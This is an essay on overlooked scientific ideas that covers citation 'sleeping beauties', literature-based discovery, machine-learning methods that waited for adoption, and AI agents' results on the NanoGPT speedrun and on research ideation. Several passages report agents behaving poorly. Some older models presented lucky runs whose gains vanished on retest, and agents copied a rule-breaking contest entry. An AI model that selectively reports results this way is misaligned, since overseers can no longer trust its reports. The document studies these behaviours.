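A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets few citations for years and then suddenly gets many. Earlier studies set arbitrary limits for how long a paper had to sleep and how many citations it then had to attract. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced those limits with a score that works for any paper, the beauty coefficient B:

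B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations a paper received t years after publication, and ℓₜ is the number it would have received if its citations had risen in a straight line from the year of publication to its most-cited year. The sum stops at that year. For example, a paper that nobody cites for 20 years and then gets 100 citations in one year has a B of 950. If it had received five citations in each year between publication and the peak, B would be 171, and if its citations had risen in a straight line, B would be zero.

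Ke and colleagues calculated B, a measure of delayed recognition, for about 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century. The highest score belonged to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption that began to be widely cited in 2002. The researchers found no gap in scores between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which are recognized late, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Chance doesn't seem to explain the high scores either. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper scored above 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722.

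Long delays are still uncommon, even though the scores form a continuous range. A score of about 33 was enough for the top 1%, and a paper with no citations for ten years and eight in the next year would score 36. The 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about one in 22,000, scored at least 318. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes delayed recognition as "more or less rare". *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of becoming often cited falls rapidly the longer the neglect lasts.

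Late citations often don't mean that anyone missed the idea. Several of the most extreme cases in the data are not clear missed opportunities. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis began rising sharply in 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for decades without citing him. The papers that introduced Fisher's exact test and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm also have high scores, although both methods became standard long ago. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide began rising sharply in 2007, shortly after physicists had isolated graphene and given chemists a new reason to want the oxide.

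For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network, for instance, went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test. This suggests looking for overlooked ideas in the literature of neighbouring fields, which a language model can search far more widely than a person.

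In October 2025, a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 of them as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5, found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and notable partial progress on ten more. Some mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. Overlooked solutions can also inflate counts of AI successes on this list. One study of 700 problems is often summarised as 13 successes, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions that the AI found in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the AI in that study with solving four open problems on its own.

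### Joining separate results

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson described what he called undiscovered public knowledge. Suppose one set of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C, but if the two groups of researchers never read each other's work, the connection can go unnoticed even though both findings are public.

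His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which the cold sharply reduces blood flow to the fingers and toes. The search, as *EpiphaNet* describes it, went roughly like this:

1. Swanson looked through the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. He then searched for papers about those properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
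3. The two sets of papers did not cite each other, so the connection was probably new.
4. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Two years later, doctors reported a trial with 32 patients. In the full results, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks of fish oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method. The trial supports the hypothesis, but only weakly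 because it was small. The doctors said they ran it because fish oil improves how blood vessels respond to poor circulation, so they may have had the idea independently. If so, people would have found this connection in about 1988 without Swanson.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) lists seven hypotheses, from ten years of work, that connect separate research literatures. The most successful linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through 11 indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence. In two of the seven, both about Alzheimer's disease, researchers already knew of a link, and the method only suggested new mechanisms or risks. The software listed words that appeared in the titles of both literatures, but an expert still had to decide which connections made sense.

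That judgement was the difficult part. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th in the ranking for migraine. A more sophisticated ranking put both even lower. No medical researcher could run a thousand trials to reach fish oil, which may help explain why, as of 2010, few biomedical scientists had taken up such tools.

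Quick tests make a long search much more practical. Karpathy's agent needed five minutes to test a change to a small language model. At that rate, a researcher with one chip could reach the 1,025th candidate in about three and a half days. Many of the apparent successes would be noise, so they would need retesting, but the search would still be practical. An early robot scientist called Adam tested hypotheses about yeast genes in this way. *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12, six of which were already in the literature.

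However, joining distant results may produce mostly modest ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, analysed 49 million papers and found that those with unusual combinations of references were less likely to be disruptive. They also interviewed scientists, who agreed on ten landmark breakthroughs, all of which replaced a dominant idea within their own field. The Transformer similarly replaced the LSTM for processing language, but its designers built it largely from recently published parts, including attention and shortcut connections, so the same idea can both recombine existing work and replace a dominant approach.

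### How quickly people find ripe ideas

It is harder to show that people could have had an idea much earlier than they did. Wang and Barabási suggest the steam engine as perhaps the most overlooked idea in science, because for centuries people watched boiling water rattle the lids of kettles. But a useful engine also needs cylinders and valves that hold steam under pressure. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how the writer Brian Potter used Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier, and found that most could not have come much sooner.

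If people find ideas soon after they become possible, two teams should often find the same one at about the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* uses a 1966 survey of scientists to estimate that about 2.5% of research projects lost out to someone who published first. It also cites a study of structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, which found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

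At these low rates, if the only person working on a typical idea drops it, the idea is more likely than not to go unpublished for the next 20 years. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%.

Important ideas are more likely to be found because more people look for them. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years is 12%. Potter's earlier essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, covers 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and finds more than one independent effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*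 makes the stronger claim that two or more teams arrived at almost every significant technology at nearly the same time.

Potter's figures measure the speed of discovery less directly than Clancy's, because he counts efforts that were decades apart, such as a physicist's 1926 patent on a transistor concept and the patent Bell Labs filed 22 years later. His list also includes only inventions that succeeded. When many people are close to an idea, both a first and a second discovery become more likely, so a list of successes exaggerates how often good ideas have a second discoverer.

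Delays seem to be longer when research communities are isolated from each other. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. Clancy retells how the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the opening of Soviet mathematics after 1990 does not seem to have transformed the field, perhaps because the most important results had already spread abroad or been discovered independently.

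Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being overlooked are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect. Potter is less worried because duplication was common on his list even though it includes some inventions of that kind, but he calls this weak evidence. In machine learning, teams seem to converge quickly on solutions to problems that everyone recognises. For example, two groups published variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, within about a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14. So the field's overlooked ideas are probably mostly ones that looked unpromising before anyone tested them.

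### Machine-learning ideas that waited

A long gap between discovery and use doesn't by itself show that an idea was overlooked. Wang and Barabási note that 80% of the most transformative drugs of a recent 25-year period trace back to basic discoveries published an average of 31 years before the drugs were approved. Much of that time went into developing and testing the drugs. Similarly, if a machine-learning idea needed faster chips, more data or larger models, only the years after these became available count as time when it was overlooked.

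The dates under "useful from" are rough judgements.

| Idea | Published | Useful from | Widely used | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1969 | 1986 | 2012 | Researchers preferred smooth functions, and few trained deep networks |
| Shortcut connections between layers | 1988 | 2012 | 2016 | Most networks had too few layers to need them |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 2009 | 2012 | Most uses needed graphics chips and large sets of labelled images |
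| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024 | The gains grow with scale, and training was unstable |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2022 | Early results were poor, and most researchers used a rival method |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 2020 | 2022 | Nobody had published a systematic test |

The first five ideas took a combined 134 years to go from publication to wide use. Going by these dates, they were useful for only 47 of those years, and the rectified linear unit accounts for 26 of the 47.

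Convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern in every part of an image, are a poor example of a neglected idea, though a popular one. Banks were already using them to read cheques in the 1990s. Photographs required much more computing power and data, and convolutional networks became the leading method for them within three years of the 2009 release of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, also spread quickly once people had a use for them. Networks became much deeper after 2012, and in 2015 two groups independently published versions that made very deep networks trainable. The second version, the residual connection, was in wide use within about a year.

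The rectified linear unit is a better case. It outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise returns the input unchanged, which takes less computation than the smooth curves most researchers used instead. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969, and anyone training networks after backpropagation became popular in 1986 could have tried it with almost no effort. But its main benefit is in deep networks, which few people trained before about 2006. If we count from 2006, people overlooked it for six years instead of 26, and the total for the five ideas falls from 47 years to 27.

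Diffusion models were also largely usable from the start. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in 2015, but it attracted little interest until 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced much better images with a simpler training objective and a better network. The 2020 experiments on small images would probably have been feasible on 2015 chips, though slower. Meanwhile, most of the field was working on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, so the delay seems to have come from too many researchers pursuing the same approach.

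Mixture-of-experts is harder to classify as overlooked. Google showed its value for language in 2017 with a large model, but only a few organisations could train one that size. Estimates of the gain vary widely, so other developers may have missed a large improvement, or may have had good reason to avoid the difficulty of making it work. Companies also keep their designs secret, so some may have adopted it well before 2024.

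Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, works well only in large models, so people couldn't have found it much before 2020. OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, and anyone with access could then have tested the method in an afternoon, but Jason Wei and colleagues at Google didn't publish their tests until January 2022. Studies of late citations would not detect this 18-month gap, because it came before publication and there was no delay afterward.

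The Kaplan rule for balancing model size and data is a similar case with much more money at stake. Companies followed it for about two years. The experiments that corrected it were expensive, but they cost little compared with the training runs they could have improved. This counts against the argument that competing companies would already have found any idea worth a large sum, although two years is a short delay for science.

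### Why recorded delays mislead

All these examples are ideas that someone eventually found, so they are weak evidence of how many are still missing. Suppose two fields each start with 100 good ideas that people have overlooked, and each idea has a 2% chance of being discovered every year in Field A and a 10% chance in Field B. After 20 years, a historian would find, on average, about 33 late discoveries in Field A and 88 in Field B, although Field A would have about 67 ideas left to find and Field B only 12.

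| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas found | 33 | 88 |
| Average recorded delay | 10 years | 7 years |
| Ideas still missing | 67 | 12 |

The recorded delays are similar, although Field A has more than five times as many ideas left. The true average wait in Field A is 50 years, but the historian can't see the ideas that take longest. Short recorded delays are therefore weak evidence that a field has few overlooked ideas.

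Memorable stories, on the other hand, make long-overlooked good ideas seem more common than they are. People retell the rectified linear unit's 43-year wait but forget the methods that spread within months and the much larger number of old papers that everyone was right to ignore. In hindsight, a vague early proposal can also look like a finished idea. The Roots of Progress distinguishes a demonstration from a practical invention that removes the obstacles to widespread use. Dating an idea from its first demonstration makes the delay look longer.

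Wang and Barabási warn that earlier scientists may have explored many apparent gaps in the literature, found nothing and never reported it. A historian who counted every gap as a missed opportunity would wrongly include those failures.

A better estimate would start with a sample of ideas chosen regardless of whether they were later adopted. Researchers could draw a few hundred methods at random from the machine-learning conference papers of 2018, leave out those already in common use, and test the rest on a well-tuned modern model at several sizes. They would have to decide in advance how large an improvement counts, and repeat each apparent success to rule out chance. The share that passed would directly estimate how often researchers ignore a published idea that works, though it would not cover ideas that nobody has proposed.

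## The NanoGPT speedrun as a measured case

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone who beats the record publishes the new code, so others can see what changed, when, and how much time it saved. This makes overlooked ideas easier to study.

The rules listed on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of scientific software, allow a model with 124 million active parameters (those it uses for any one token) and one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and at 3.28 it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Since the machine and the target are fixed, any cut in training time is a gain in software efficiency.

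### Where the first 31-fold speedup came from

The starting program took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A researcher at METR went through the code for each record, with help from an AI coding tool, and sorted the ideas by origin.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | Flash Attention 3 | 6.7× |
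| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Connections borrowed from the U-Net | 3.0× |
| Invented during the contest | The Muon optimiser | 1.6× |

These figures multiply to about 31, allowing for rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas contributed more than half of the speedup and inventions about 14%. At first, contestants were mostly catching up with existing research, because the starting program lacked many known methods. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

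That invention was Muon. When a network learns from a batch of text, the suggested change to each of its weight matrices is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Muon evens out these strengths. It scales them to lie between 0 and 1, then replaces each strength x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ about five times in a row. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Strong directions end up in the same range, so the weak ones also contribute to learning. Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

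The U-Net connections came from image processing. In a U-Net, early layers pass their results directly to late layers, and in record 11 a contributor added similar connections to the speedrun's Transformer. Both architectures were well known, so the contributor combined two published ideas.

Another discovery was a bug rather than a new method. The compiled code silently ignored window_size, the setting that controls how far back in the text the model can look. People missed the bug for months, until an AI agent called Station noticed it.

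Station was one of four AI systems that had each shared credit for a record with a person by April 2026. Their gains were small. *Aster* (2026) reports a gain of 1.6% for the Aster system, and 0.9% and 1.3% for two earlier ones. In June, a system from the company Recursive cut the record by about 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61*. METR found no deep ideas in the first four AI contributions. But recent human records were mostly similar, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

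### What each further 1% cost people

By early 2025, the record was about three minutes and seemed to have stalled. Then it fell by 20% in three months. Most of those improvements came from one hobbyist, who describes them in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. He had been looking at language models for only six months, in his free time. He advises against relying on papers, because they lead people to ideas that others have already tried. He preferred to study how the model handled particular pieces of text. For example, he examined how it could perfectly predict a long web address the second time the address appeared, which led him to extend how far back in the text the model could attend after training.

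In July 2026, METR estimated that each 1% cut in the speedrun's training time takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before record 19, a 1% cut cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly borrowing methods that other researchers had already developed.

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors reported 142 hours of work for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%. For the six records, however, the model's total was 37% below the contributors' total, and correcting for that gives 16 hours per 1%. The correction uses the interview data, so the two results are not independent.

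The work probably took more hours than this estimate. One contributor mentioned spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread across his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported. The estimate also omits the research in the papers they drew on and the time of people who tried but never set a record. The model's estimates for individual records were poor, such as seven hours for a change that had taken 40.

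More surprisingly, each 1% gain in speed took hardly any more effort as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In a standard economic model of research, this effort is proportional to the technology's efficiency raised to the power β. If β were 1, doubling the speed would have doubled the effort needed for the next 1%. METR found a β of about zero. It doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and much of the evidence comes from the AI model's unreliable estimates. However, both contributors said that experience and better tools made them faster while the remaining ideas became harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

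Returns to research can be low even if the cost of each 1% improvement stays constant. Between record 19 and April 2026, cumulative spending rose about fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, while speed a little more than doubled. That makes r about 0.5. It would be higher if the spending total included all the earlier research that the contest built on, because contributors would then have increased that total by a much smaller percentage.

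Most of the time went into failures. Over one Christmas holiday, a contributor tried about 30 ideas in three days, and one worked: paired-head attention, a new variant of Transformer attention, which saved 3.1%. A lack of ideas seems to have limited progress in this contest more than a lack of testing. Each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

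### How METR's agents compared with people

Early AI agents did not do well on the speedrun, even though their ability to keep proposing ideas might help if ideas are the bottleneck. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents a description of the change that had produced the next record, and they still struggled to match its speedup. Later that year, Jin, Hendryx and Nath had OpenAI's o3 model write about 900 versions of the program for *Progress over Points* (2025). The best one cut the time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, or 1.4%, mainly by storing large matrices at lower precision.

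METR's July study tested six newer models. Each began with record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100 chips. METR compared the gains with what people would have achieved for the same money. The two are equal at the agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become better value than the agent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress but had only selected lucky runs. Their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

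The horizon depends heavily on how much human work costs, which is uncertain. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120; if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The gains don't depend on that assumption and amount to one or two typical human records.

Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of data loading, which the agent found by studying the timing of each training step. He would have rejected a change that stopped updating parts of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because it worked only for that exact target. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mainly combinations of a few settings.

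METR's set-up was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. Cheaper experiments would have let the agents reach the same gains for less. But the agents' progress had slowed so much by the end that METR doubts cheaper experiments would have made the total gain much larger.

### Results on the optimiser track

Agents did much better on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial values of the parameters. The winner is whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

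Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds training tools, let two agents work on this track for about two weeks in the spring. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 training runs. The better agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

That record depended heavily on human work. The agents could read the contest's public submissions, and the winning program relied on Contra-Muon, a method that a human contributor had just published. The Claude agent found the method only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent after it stopped working. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent beat the baseline.

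The agents also gave up on some ideas too easily. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. At one point the Claude agent wrote "every marginal lever exhausted" in its log. Its best result in that phase was 3,100 steps. By August, the human record was 2,600, so the step count could still have fallen by at least 16%.

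Prime Intellect then ran a larger study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, without internet access. The study included 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. All of them started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, 690 more than the human record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and Kimi K3, the best of the Chinese models, closed 52.2%.

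No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model, regardless of which company built it, found the same winning ideas, all similar to ones already in the literature. The stronger models stood out because they ran experiments better. They repeated borderline tests, removed components that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

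The number of experiments doesn't explain the difference. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5's best run included 811 experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol's included 963 but closed only 35.9% of the gap. Luck played a part, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the results show what a model can do on a good attempt more than what it usually does.

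OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes similar crowding in another contest, among people who work with agents. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best model that would fit, along with its code, into 16 megabytes. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using agents. Many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. When an entry that broke the rules scored well, other agents sometimes copied and built on it. But agents also made odd ideas easier to try. On a separate leaderboard for experimental approaches, half of the entries beat OpenAI's simple baseline.

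### Why the two sets of results differ

METR's best agent gained 1.5%, while Prime Intellect's best agent achieved most of an improvement that had taken people months to make. The two results are easier to compare as percentages. Both studies also included two of the same models, which helps separate the effect of the task from the effect of better models.

| | Time saved on the main track (METR) | Steps saved on the optimiser track (Prime Intellect) |
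|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | not tested | 17.1% |
| Human record | – | 21.0% |

Opus 4.8 saved over five times as much on the optimiser track, probably mainly because METR's agents started with a program that people had already improved 77 times, whereas Prime Intellect's started with one that lacked many of the improvements people had since found. The optimiser track is also more forgiving, because a method that needs fewer steps counts as an improvement even if each step takes longer.

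Better models explain much of the rest. Fable 5 saved twice as much as Opus 4.8 from the same starting point, though it also ran for almost nine days instead of three. GPT-5.5 did poorly in both studies. It reached 2,950 steps in the spring, when it had two weeks and could read human submissions, and 3,234 in August, when it ran for only about a day.

The tests also measure different things. Closing a gap people have already closed shows that an agent can rebuild and tune known methods, some of which it may remember from training. Only a gain beyond the best existing program shows the agent has found something people overlooked. On the main track, a benchmark from the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days and no internet access. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

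Both studies predate the models released since August 2026, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

### The sixfold gain of October 2026

METR's agents were working on a program that still had a lot of room for improvement. In October 2026, seven months after record 78, Brunborg (2026) announced a record of 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, which is almost 13 times as fast as the program that Opus 4.8 had improved by 1.5%.

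Most of this came from two jumps. A bundle of changes first cut the record from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds with one main idea, a nearly sixfold speedup and more than all the records since January 2025 had achieved together. It works like this:

1. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training. Brunborg uses them to search 37 billion tokens of training text for short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, and to record which token usually comes next.
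2. When the model meets one of these sequences, it receives the most common next tokens as hints.
3. During training, the model learns how far to trust the hints.

Web text is full of stock phrases and quotations, and a small model that trains for a few seconds can't learn them all. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. In such passages, hints typically raise the probability a model gives the correct next token from 1% to 3% up to 83% to 97%. Most of the benefit comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. Because the model predicts this text so well with hints, it needs much less training to reach an average loss of 3.28.

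Counting n-grams is much older than neural language models, and the idle processors had been available since the contest began. Contributors had been moving towards the idea. Record 62 gave the model a lookup table for pairs of tokens and saved 5.3%, and the bundle that reached 39.9 seconds included a much larger table. Even so, dozens of people and many agent runs had missed a sixfold gain for more than two years.

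This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend the steady trend of small improvements. At METR's price of $2,500 for each 1%, a sixfold speedup would have cost about $440,000, well over METR's $250,000 estimate for all work on the contest up to April 2026. The cost of the next small gain was therefore a poor guide to how much improvement remained. METR warned that its method works best when progress is smooth.

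It is less clear how much the hints would help a large model. The gain would probably be much smaller, because a large model trains on far more text and has room to memorise many common phrases. Better prediction of stock phrases also does little for abilities like reasoning. The sixfold gain is real headroom for the speedrun but may improve a commercial model very little.

### How far the results carry over

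Other speedrun gains may not transfer to large models either. Muon proved useful in models thousands of times larger, but Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that methods from its track would work in real training.

The contest rewards using the chips more efficiently as well as reducing the computation needed. METR cites one analysis that puts the speedup since GPT-2 in 2019 at 707-fold on fixed hardware. But the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30-fold over seven years. Large AI companies already employ specialists to get the most from their chips, so they may have less to gain from further hardware optimization.

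Quick testing makes the speedrun unusually easy for an automated researcher. Results are still noisy, so Prime Intellect accepted a record only after eight training runs with an average loss slightly below the target, and METR ran promising programs more than 40 times. This much repetition is practical only because a run takes a minute or two.

Models may also recall existing speedrun improvements instead of discovering them. When METR started agents from a much older record, one wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a later record. METR did not count those runs as evidence about discovery. It chose record 78 for the main study partly because none of the models showed any knowledge of later records.

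The public history contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how many ideas people and agents tried for each one that worked. Prime Intellect's published logs partly fill this gap for agents, but no equivalent exists for human contributors. It is also getting harder to tell which records are human. If most entrants now use agents, as they did in Parameter Golf, a record under a person's name may include a good deal of AI work, and a comparison of agents with "human" progress will partly be a comparison with other agents.

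## Whether automated researchers find what people missed

The agents that Prime Intellect ran on the speedrun kept arriving at the same methods, whichever company had built the model. If automated researchers generally explore the same ideas people have already explored, they will speed up the search but miss many of the ideas that people missed. Studies of the ideas automated researchers propose suggest that they search narrowly. In mathematics, though, they have recently proved results that generations of people failed to prove.

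### How varied AI-generated ideas are

The largest study of this is by Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. Its first version covered machine learning and worked like this:

1. They grouped papers from three leading conferences into research areas according to shared references, and kept the 19 areas that were active in every year from 2022 to 2025.
2. They drew 2,140 sets of five related papers and gave the titles and abstracts in each set to AI research agents.
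3. They ran four types of agent on six open models. Every prompt asked for something new, and one demanded an idea "unlike anything seen before". This produced 37,802 usable ideas.
4. They turned each idea and each human paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

Two AI ideas from the same area had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for two human papers. Ideas from different models resembled each other almost as closely as ideas from the same model. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers, with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for later human papers that cited at least two of them. In 85.1% of the AI ideas, the research question already appeared in the starting papers. The agents varied their methods more than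 their questions, mostly by recombining known methods.

A revised version from July 2026 covers 12 fields and 219,655 ideas. The average distance between AI ideas was 0.554, about 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. The same comparison in the first version gives a gap of roughly a quarter. The fields, the models and the text processing all changed between versions, so it is hard to say why the gap shrank. Mathematics showed no such narrowing.

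The study's design probably causes some of the narrowness. The 19 areas in the first version contained only 1,035 papers, so each paper must have appeared in about ten starting sets on average. The comparison papers came from people who had read much more than five abstracts and had presumably dropped ideas that were already published, whereas every AI idea counted. A later paper that cites two of the five may also have started from other work. Most of the models were small, and only about 1% of the runs in the revised version used a proprietary model, GPT-5.4. The study is good evidence that an agent given a few abstracts produces ideas close to them, but weaker evidence about a frontier model that can search a whole literature.

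Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) also found duplication in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, all about prompting language models. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and new ones became rarer as the model generated more.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) generated one research direction for each of 24 researchers, eight in each of three areas, and found 22 distinct ideas. That result is compatible with a small pool of ideas, because eight people make only 28 pairs, or 84 across the three areas. If two of those pairs matched, that is about what we would expect from a model drawing at random from 42 equally likely ideas per area. The sample is tiny, so the true pool could easily be several times larger or smaller, but even a pool several times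 larger would be small for thousands of automated researchers to share.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that every idea in a large collection might look new compared with the literature, even if most are variants of a few templates. Scoring ideas one at a time therefore can't detect this repetition.

AI may also narrow what human scientists study. In the study of 41 million papers that Musser described, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6% smaller, and later papers engaged less with one another. Scientists who take up AI may differ in other ways, and many of the tools in the data are older than language models. The most likely explanation is that AI tools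 work best where data is plentiful, so people who use them move towards established topics. The same would apply to an automated researcher, perhaps more strongly, since it can't easily collect new data.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

In the 2024 study, expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with the evidence that the AI's ideas cover a narrow range, because a model can produce the same surprising idea many times.

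In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, at roughly 100 hours each. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects the changes in score between the proposal and the finished project:

| Quality | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
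| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterward, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference too small to show that the AI ideas were worse. The researchers who carried out the projects changed only experimental details, so they probably didn't spoil good ideas.

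Proposals that look like overlooked ideas therefore often don't work. Counting overlooked ideas by asking a model for a list will give too high a number, even if experts grade the list. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may judge their own ideas better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), cites a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

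### Attempts to widen the search

Telling agents to be novel doesn't seem to be enough, since every agent Tang and Yang tested already had such instructions. Using several models didn't help much either, presumably because their developers train them on largely the same text.

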